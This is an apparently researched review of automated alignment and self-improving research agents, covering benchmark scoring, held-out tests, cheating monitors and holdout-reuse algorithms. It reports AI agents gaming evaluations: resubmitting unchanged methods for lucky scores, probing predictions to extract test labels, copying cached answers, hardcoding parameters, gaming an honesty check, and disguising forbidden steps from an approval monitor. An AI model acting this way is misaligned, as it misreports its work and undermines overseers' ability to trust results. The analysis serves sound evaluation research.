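The benchmarks have three roles. The agents optimise three to five *hill-climbing* benchmarks for each failure. A *held-out* benchmark tests the same failure with different material, and the operating system stops the agents from reading its files. Three *capability* benchmarks check that the model hasn't lost general ability: MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following precise instructions. The evaluator disqualifies any method that clearly lowers one of these, whatever its score.

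For each hill-climbing benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model improves from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark, it has closed 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it fails to improve one of them at all, its overall score is zero, and gains on the others can't make up for that.

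### Gains on all ten failures

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Best overall score | Material in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception under pressure | 163 | 82% | New situations that reward deceit |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | Agents that use tools |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | A different family of disguises |
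| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | European data-protection law |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other games from an optimised benchmark |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | False premises, with repeated pushback |

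On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, that would happen about once in a thousand times, so at least some of the gains are real. But the paper plots the held-out scores without printing their values, so readers can't tell exactly how much of each gain carried over. Beating the untrained model is also a weak test, since a method that closed 82% of the gap on the visible benchmarks and 5% on the held-out one would pass.

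The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. They had used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so Petri was the only test not used in the selection. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and the methods also improved larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

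For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard as well as the winner:

| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in behaviour came in the lower half of the leaderboard. From the middle to the top, the score the agents were optimising kept rising while the audit results hardly changed. The method at the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a positive score, but it did significantly worse on the audit than no training.

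Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may already be about as safe as they can get, or the returns may diminish smoothly without ever reaching zero. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations, and some of the top method's lead could also be luck.

### What the capability check let through

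The winning methods all passed the capability check, but they all lowered the IFEval score. On five of the ten failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. If training had no effect on instruction-following, ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely, even allowing for some runs sharing a starting model.

The check missed this because it rejects a method only when the 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap. With 200 test prompts, that requires a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The threshold for a standard test of the difference between two scores is lower by a factor of √2, at about 8 or 9 points, so that test would probably have caught all five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. A loop that selects for the safety score will tend to favour methods that lose as much ability as the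 check allows.

Stricter checks mattered more in a week-long run in which 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the loop rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the loop would have selected a model that looked much safer but was less useful. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check.

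### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt per idea

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and ran the training with three random seeds. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

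The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could test and revise their methods. They also point out that the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and that the human participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

The scoring formula is another reason for caution. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. An idea that helped on two benchmarks but not on a third would have scored zero, and its author had no chance to fix it. On the other four failures, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours.

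A separate experiment compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon the human ideas, so the result doesn't show that those ideas were useless. In runs on jailbreaks, teams that started from five different ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 methods.

### What the held-out benchmark shares with the visible ones

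Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones. The deception benchmarks, for example, cover only lying under pressure. Lying on instruction is a different problem and may need a different fix, so a model could pass all of these benchmarks and still lie when told to.

For power seeking and privacy, the held-out questions come from another part of a benchmark that the agents were optimising. They can reveal a method that fits particular games or regulations, but they're much less likely to reveal a flaw in how the benchmark's designers wrote or graded the questions, because that flaw would probably affect both parts.

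A method can also score well on a single held-out benchmark without working in general. In one experiment, a team of agents optimised only one of the prompt-injection benchmarks. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one. But on two other prompt-injection benchmarks the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it did worse than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimise as many benchmarks as possible.

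They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on three other benchmarks was close to zero.

Petri tests a wider range of situations because its auditor invents new scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the agents were also Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Petri also stops being an independent test once a loop optimises its score. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 and used Petri as the score. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65% is the highest of many scores from the same kind of audit that guided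 the search.

### Weak teachers and shortcuts that transferred

An earlier Anthropic study had already shown that shortcuts can survive a change of test data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

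PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the strong student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chat answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

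The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

Agents also extracted correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. Limiting submissions stopped these hacks only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. In the August study, agents can't change individual predictions this way because they submit a trained model instead of a list of answers.

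Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding problems. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse there. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had previously scored 0.78, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences poorly, and they tried only one way of doing so, so the result is weak evidence that the method can't work at that scale.

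The shortcuts on the mathematics and coding data are more worrying for anyone who relies on held-out tests. On mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and how often each model was right. Neither trick is evidence about learning from a weak teacher, yet methods that exploited such patterns also scored well on the held-out problems. Those problems were harder or came from different competitions, but the researchers had built them in the same way as the original problems, so they contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

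### Submitting the same method again

In the August study, a monitor checked for cheating after each run. It read the full record of each of 1,601 proposed methods, including the agent's reasoning, and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged case. The researchers excluded 39 methods, or 2.4%, and some of these involved more than one kind of cheating:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score.
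- In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the monitor that approves code.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. None was the method that the researchers reported. The cheating that the monitor found therefore barely affected the results.

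The resubmissions are a clear example of selection bias. A higher score for a different candidate may reflect a real improvement, but when an agent resubmits the same method, the capability can't have changed, so any increase is noise.

Suppose a method's true score is 60 and noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points. If an agent submits the method five times and the leaderboard keeps the best result, that result will average about 62.3. A second method with a true score of 61, submitted once, will rank below it about 70% of the time.

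One agent described its situation as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model, which makes replication the rational move". Repeating a noisy measurement is good practice if you average the results. In this example, the average of five scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so the better method would usually win. Running a method five times is a way to cheat only because the leaderboard keeps the highest score.

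Resubmission is hard to distinguish from ordinary work. An agent that changes the learning rate by 1% gets nearly the same extra chance at a lucky score as one that changes nothing, and there is little reason for the monitor to flag it. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, so many may have differed little in quality. The 2.4% figure counts rule-breaking and doesn't measure how much luck inflates the winning scores.

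The monitor may also have missed some cheating. The second review covers only cases flagged in the first pass, so it can correct false accusations but can't find missed hacks. Chen and colleagues don't say what share of hacks the monitor catches. If it caught 63%, as GPT-5.2 did on a different collection of agent records, the true number would be about 62, or 3.9%. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that didn't reveal its plans would be harder to catch.

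An agent may be able to overfit without seeing the test examples, so the claim that it "cannot overfit" is also too strong. The benchmarks are public and the instructions name them, so Opus 4.8 may know their contents from training. One flagged agent described exactly how the sycophancy benchmark words its questions and planned to imitate that wording.

### A steady staircase and what lay behind it

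Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, posted on LessWrong in August 2026, describes a run that looked successful until the researchers examined it closely. In Arcadia's loop, four to six Claude agents share a leaderboard and make a couple of hundred submissions over about 16 hours. The task in this run was to teach a model made-up groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could complete a group when given part of it. The score, accuracy on held-out data, rose steadily in steps. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

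The team then used *check-ins*. They made a copy of an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was, and whether it would behave differently without a competition. A judge model compared the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted. Where the ratings dropped, the team found that:

- one agent had ended its own run to copy a competitor;
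- another had dismissed the public score as uninformative and started optimising the held-out score directly;
- a third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row.

The third agent said that it treated each version as an independent draw because only its best score would count, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. This account is weak evidence, since it may be untrue and the question about competition was leading, but the repeated submissions are on record. Arcadia Impact judged that none of this spoiled the run as a whole. The best-so-far curve could not have revealed the repeated submissions, because lucky draws also raise it.

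In another run, which went much worse, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and language models judged the result. The agents soon discovered that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, and began to resubmit it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and supplied a human draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A second run with a different model ended the same way. Arcadia Impact suspects that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged this behaviour.

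*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also focuses mainly on research that lacks a clear measure of success. It argues that human judgement of such work is systematically flawed, so automated research could contain unnoticed errors even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and they warn that their results may not extend to work without such benchmarks.

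In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents were looking for a way to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, so that it would survive further training. Their submissions reached the maximum score almost immediately, which left almost nothing to optimise. They then designed harder tests and found a method that worked, and a repeat of the run went much the same way. Arcadia concludes that its best runs are those in which agents don't put the score first. Three case studies can't establish this, but it makes sense that agents stop resubmitting once they have nothing left to gain from it. However, people then have to judge the work by reading it, and the agents' descriptions became steadily harder to understand as the run went on.

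## Research agents that rewrite themselves

The agents in Anthropic's study could change the models they trained, but not their own code. Other loops change and score the agent itself. A research agent's harness, the code around its language model, is an ordinary program, so the agent can rewrite it and keep whichever version scores better.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are rarely practical, so working systems rely on a test score, which brings back all four sources of a false gain.

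### An agent that defeated its own honesty check

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they are improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system keeps an archive of coding agents and grows a tree of new versions from them, exploring several lines of development in parallel. Some later systems also change the evaluators along with the agents.

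*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. An automatic check searched the agent's output for these claims. One self-modified agent scored highly on the check without solving the problem. The researchers hid the checking code from agents during self-modification, and found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was not hidden. Hiding it seems to have reduced the gaming but not eliminated it.

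### Two loops with different scores

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench, also hides the data that decide which agent survives. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent *a* works on a task such as training a model or improving a scheduling program. It proposes each new candidate after seeing the earlier ones and their public scores:

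x_next = a(x_earlier, r_pub(x_earlier))

When its budget runs out, the agent submits one candidate, x̂. The evaluator scores that candidate on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score over T tasks:

g(a) = (r_priv(x̂_1) + … + r_priv(x̂_T)) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The loop keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher.

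AIDE² selects agents by their scores on private data, which puts agents that overfit the public data at a disadvantage. Suppose one agent's solutions average 0.85 on the public data and 0.70 on the private data, while another's average 0.80 and 0.75. Selection on public scores would keep the first agent, but AIDE² keeps the second. The inner agent never sees the private scores, so it can't use them to guide its search. Every agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, so a rewrite can't win just by spending more.

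The separation changed some decisions, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on the public signal. Noise would cause some of these disagreements even between equally good agents, but a loop that relied on the public signal would have had many more chances to accept a false gain.

However, the private grade is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer loop reads it after every rewrite and uses it for selection, so it is the visible score for the outer loop.

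### Eight days and 99 rewrites

The main run lasted eight days. It started from a simplified version of AIDE, Weco's earlier research agent, and tried 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The starting agent always developed its highest-scoring candidate and put the full history of its work into every prompt. The final agent switched between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and used a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the test benchmarks, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

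The seven acceptances alone are weak evidence of the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues say they show. If all 99 rewrites were exactly as good as the starting agent, chance would still produce about four new record scores, and seven or more about one time in ten. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The size of the rise is more convincing, but luck could still account for part of it. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. If the noise in a grade has a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good agents would score about 0.025 too high. That is a third of the 0.075 rise, but most of the 0.029 lead over the human-built agent, whose grade was not selected as the highest of many. Srikanth and colleagues also warn that one lucky grade can lead the loop to adopt a worse agent and build on it.

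The final agent also changed how one task was graded. The task's private scoring script failed every test case if any one crashed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the patch repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But it could raise the agent's grade without improving its solutions, and they don't say how much of the rise came from it. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect the private grading, which stricter separation would prevent.

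### Four benchmarks outside the loop

Four external benchmarks provide much better evidence because they were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better, and the ranges show one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After rewrite 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (scheduling, packing and similar problems) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
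| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, by at least 2.5 standard errors each time. The loop included no weather tasks, so the gains extend beyond the kinds of problem it selected on. Most of the improvement had come by rewrite 47, the fifth to be accepted. The last two accepted rewrites raised the grade further but clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

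The final agent outscored the human-built agent in two of the four comparisons and effectively tied with it in the other two. Its lead was nearly eight standard errors on ALE-Bench but only about two on the weather benchmark, which is a single task run three times. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent did no better than the simplified starting agent, so it was not a demanding baseline there. Srikanth and colleagues show that the human-built agent is strong by comparing it with six others on FML-Bench, where the final agent only matched it. FML-Bench limits the number of steps instead of the cost, so shorter prompts don't allow extra attempts. The final agent's advantage elsewhere may come partly from working more cheaply.

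All the external results come from agents produced in the main run. Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote every rewrite in that run, so the improved agents did none of the rewriting. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from rewrite 47 and the human-built agent each control the outer loop for three runs. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, a result they call inconclusive. AIDE² therefore shows that a loop can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent makes further improvement faster.

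All five researchers work for Weco AI, which builds such agents commercially and so has an interest in the result. They disclose the inconclusive test and the noise, but they chose the baseline and the benchmarks, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### Less reward hacking on unseen kernels

The final agent also hacked less often when writing GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had not used. Srikanth and colleagues tested each agent on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model-training program. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half its speed-up there. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% after rewrite 47, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built agent.

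The fall from 55% to 32% means nine fewer hacked combinations out of 38. That is about two standard errors if the combinations are independent, though several share the same training program. The lead over the human-built agent is three combinations, which could easily be luck. The measure also excludes any kernel that gained 2% or less in isolation, so an agent that produced fewer apparent speed-ups would have a lower rate even if it were just as inclined to hack. As in Weco's earlier kernel study, a sound kernel can count as a hack if its operation takes up little of the training time.

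If the fall is real, a simple instruction may explain some of it. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a private test will decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. The agents in the recitation study had a similar warning when they stopped memorising. A person could add such an instruction by hand, without running the loop for eight days.

The final agent also contains a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, which penalises candidates far from the median of the best ones. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the external tests, it never changed which candidate the agent chose. The loop accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, so an accepted rewrite can evidently include useless parts along with useful ones.

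### A better simulated player that fell down the ladder

AIDE² tests its agents on benchmarks, but a program that plays a game can be tested directly against people. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a team of language-model agents that built a simulator of Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game, and trained a player in it. AutoTavern revises its research process, though not its own code, by recording lessons for later sessions and adding new checks. The agents scored each player in simulated games, then entered most released versions in ranked games against people.

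The agents introduced selection bias when they chose the best of many snapshots (saved versions of the player). The chosen snapshots gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to select them but lost 0.7 points on new seeds. AutoTavern now rechecks every candidate on new seeds before releasing it.

Another false gain came from a search method that tried out moves on copies of the current game. It appeared to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points. Each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the copies revealed which cards the shop would offer and how the fights would end. Testing on new seeds would not have exposed the problem, because the copies would still have included the generator's state. When the agents gave the copies fresh random numbers, the gain became a loss of 0.65 points, with a margin of error of 1.14.

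The tenth version took 24.2% of first places in the simulator, up from 12.8% for the previous version. Against people, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The software connecting it to the game failed in 18 of those games, so the fall doesn't reliably measure how well it played. But the agents also found a weakness in its early and middle game that the simulated test had not revealed. They retrained the player, and the rating rose again with the next version.

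Even agreement between simulated and live results could mislead. At one stage they matched only because the simulator made late-game opponents too strong and also overstated the player's growth, and the two errors cancelled out. Fixing only one of them would have made the simulator more accurate but widened the gap between its results and the live ones. Much of the simulated progress was still real, since the player's rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000 by the end of the project.

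### A self-revision that cost too much

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) adopted AIDE²'s split between public and private scores for a system that works on open problems, mostly in mathematics and physics. The system can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and procedures, but a program it can't edit accepts or rejects them. The score must not fall by more than 0.03 on either the development tasks or the held-out tasks, and the cost must not exceed 1.5 times the current version's.

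Only one change that the system derived from its own experience has been tested against this rule. The change added four pieces of advice, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had covered. The score on the development tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but the cost rose to 2.02 times the original, so the program rejected the change. Ganesan acknowledges that the gain was within the noise. The held-out tasks could not have shown an improvement, because both versions scored the maximum of 1.000 on them.

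The rejection was reasonable, but it means the original system produced all the discoveries in the paper, several with help from changes that Ganesan made by hand. He writes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. The tolerance of 0.03 is also a weakness, because a series of accepted changes could each lose slightly less than that, and the losses could add up unless someone also compares the latest version with the original.

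Ganesan's more useful evidence shows agents exploiting gaps in the scoring. One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent wrote four of the network's five parameters into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count, and claimed a one-parameter network after two and a half minutes. Private test sums would not have exposed this, because the network could add. In a search for planets, another agent noticed that the scorer set no limit on credit for single dips in a star's brightness, and submitted 240 of them.

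Both agents described the loophole in their notes or reports, so Ganesan recommends reading these as an easy way to detect gaming. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the public score of the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from a flawed scorer that he later fixed.

He also tried letting agents choose a problem and write the scorer. In one of three trials, the scorer gave better solutions lower scores. None of the checks caught the mistake, including calibration cases, an audit designed to fool the scorer and an independent check of the result, because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly.

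### Perfect marks from cached answers

A private test does not protect against inflated scores if the agent can find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrite the instructions for skills such as reviewing contracts. In early runs, the agents copied the expected answers from files left over from previous evaluations and passed all 47 cases in one test suite. With the files removed and the agent isolated, the same skill passed 32 cases (68.1%). Across six suites, runs with access to the answers always scored 100%, while isolated runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

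Repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by no more than one case, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The isolated agents also had no tools, which may have made some cases harder, so the cached answers may not account for the whole drop. But the records show agents opening the files and copying the answers.

A faulty test case revealed the problem. It required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation, which no sensible analysis would do. An honest agent could therefore pass at most 46 of the 47 cases, so a perfect score meant that something was wrong.

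Another of Wahi's loops rewrote the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite deleted the entire scoring guide. The model stopped producing ratings in the expected format, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the typical human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the rewrite, a false gain that required no access to the answers.

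### One edit in four nights

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits the weights of its own language model instead of its harness. The agent is based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and does household tasks in a text simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Between periods of work, during what the paper calls nights, it studies its record, edits its weights and compares the edited model with the current one on the same practice tasks and random seeds. If an edit looks useful, the agent can request one confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks before deciding whether to keep it.

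On the second of four nights, the agent found that it was wasting about a third of its steps because its reasoning reached the 512-token limit before it chose an action. It changed one of the model's 1,184 blocks of weights to shorten its replies. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points in the confirmation test and by 6.4 on the held-out tasks used for the final evaluation. One would expect the two results to be similar, because the confirmation was a single test on reserved tasks.

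Before reading the data for the final evaluation, Fan and colleagues chose five measures and a significance level for each. Both versions of the agent attempted every held-out task with 48 new random seeds. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unchanged agent 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 points with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2. The other four measures, including the number of steps and tokens used, improved too. Choosing the measures in advance prevented the researchers from reporting only the favourable results. But the five measures are closely related, since fewer cut-off replies would tend to improve all of them. A higher token limit might also have prevented many of those cut-offs.

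The confirmation test is less reliable at catching drops in the completion rate. An edit passes if it clearly reduces the targeted problem and doesn't clearly lower the completion rate. If results vary as much as in the final evaluation, the standard error of the change in completion rate on 256 tasks is about 3.3 points, so an edit that lowered the rate by three points would usually pass. The test was still useful on the fourth night, when the agent saw more completed tasks in practice but discarded the edit because it found no such gain on the reserved tasks.

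Fan and colleagues describe the result as "multi-round, stable, continual self-improvement", which is too strong for one accepted edit in four nights. They point out that the gain lasted through the third and fourth nights, but the agent did not change its weights again on those nights, so little could have undone it. They also conclude that the ability appears only in larger models, because a 4-billion-parameter and a 9-billion-parameter model kept no edits. But each of those models ran for only one night, and the largest model kept nothing on three nights out of four.

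The confirmation tests also draw on a pool of only 300 reserved tasks, so any two tests share at least 212 tasks. This reuse hardly matters with two confirmation tests in four nights, but over hundreds of nights the loop would begin to favour edits that happened to suit those 300 tasks.

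## Rules for revealing scores and accepting changes

A reserved test set like the household agent's becomes less reliable the more it is used. Collecting new data for every test would prevent this but would be very expensive. Two algorithms from 2015 instead limit how much each result reveals about the test set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, but a development loop can use it unchanged. Someone first chooses a step size η. For a score such as accuracy, the evaluator then does the following with each candidate:

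1. It scores the candidate on the hidden rows without revealing the result.
2. If the result beats the last published score by more than η, it rounds the result to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it.
3. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again.

Suppose the step is 2 points and the published score is 70%. If a candidate scores 71.2%, the loop receives "70%", which doesn't show whether the candidate was slightly better or much worse than the current best. If a candidate scores 72.7%, the loop receives "72%", and the next candidate has to score above 74%.

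With a step of 2 points, the published score can rise only about 50 times, however many candidates the loop submits. Every other submission gets the last published score back, so a run can unfold in relatively few ways. This limits overfitting for the same reason Bertran and colleagues' short summaries do. It also defeats the majority-vote attack, which needs a score for every random answer sheet. Under the Ladder, the attacker learns something only when a sheet clearly beats the record, and each new record makes the next one less likely.

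If the n hidden rows are independent random draws from the population of interest, the published score after k candidates is very likely to be within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far. With ordinary leaderboard scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). No efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² candidates if each one may depend on the earlier answers, but the Ladder avoids this limit because it gives no estimate for candidates other than the best so far.

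The guarantee covers the worst case, so it is weak for small test sets. With 100 candidates and 1,000 rows, even the best η guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error stays below about 33 points. With a million rows, the bound falls to about 3.3 points. Blum and Hardt's simulated attack produced far less bias than that with only 4,000 labels.

Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the candidate with the current best row by row and requires a gain of more than one standard error. A useless candidate passes this test about one time in six. Blum and Hardt call the test "primarily heuristic" because it doesn't correct for the number of candidates or for their dependence on earlier answers. When they reran the photograph contest with this version, the top ten barely changed, so the rule did honest competitors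 little harm.

The protection weakens if one competitor holds several accounts, each with its own published score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of rows needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that work in parallel and share what they learn pose the same problem, so they should have one published score between them.

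### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, allow the analyst to study one dataset freely but to consult a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. In a development loop, the visible data would play the first role and the hidden data the second. Someone sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget B. For each candidate, the algorithm then:

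1. calculates the score on both datasets;
2. adds random noise to the threshold;
3. returns the visible score if the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold;
4. otherwise returns the hidden score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one;
5. stops answering once the budget reaches zero.

A candidate that scores 75% on the visible data and 73% on the hidden data would normally receive "75%", which reveals only that the gap is small. A candidate that scores 75% on the visible data and 62% on the hidden data might receive "62.6%", and this would use up one unit of the budget.

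The noise prevents the loop from working out individual labels, which an agent could otherwise extract one at a time, as agents did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. With the noise added, changing any single row barely changes the probability of any given answer. Computer scientists developed this property, called *differential privacy*, to protect personal records. Dwork and colleagues use it because a loop that can learn almost nothing about individual rows can't fit itself to them.

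If there are enough hidden rows, drawn independently at random, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of rows needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a loop can submit a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that 100 questions, with a budget of ten and answers within 5 points at 95% confidence, require about 55 million rows. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use.

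Their experiment used 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden rows, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random label. The analyst kept columns that correlated with the label in the same direction on both datasets, then built a classifier that took a vote across the 500 strongest. It appeared more than 63% accurate on both datasets, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout to check the columns, the false gain essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the columns carried real information, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

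Thresholdout is a poor way to measure small improvements, because the visible score it returns may be wrong by as much as the threshold. It also works badly for some models, such as a neural network that has memorised its training data. The network scores near 100% on that data, so every question would show a large gap between the training and holdout scores and use up the budget. Comparing the holdout with a separate validation set instead would avoid this.

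### Why neither algorithm detects a bad evaluator

Both algorithms estimate the score the same evaluator would give on unlimited new rows from the same source. If the script that counts missing answers as correct adds 3 points to a candidate's score on any sample, the Ladder publishes the gain because it exceeds the 2-point step. Thresholdout returns the inflated visible score because the hidden score is inflated too.

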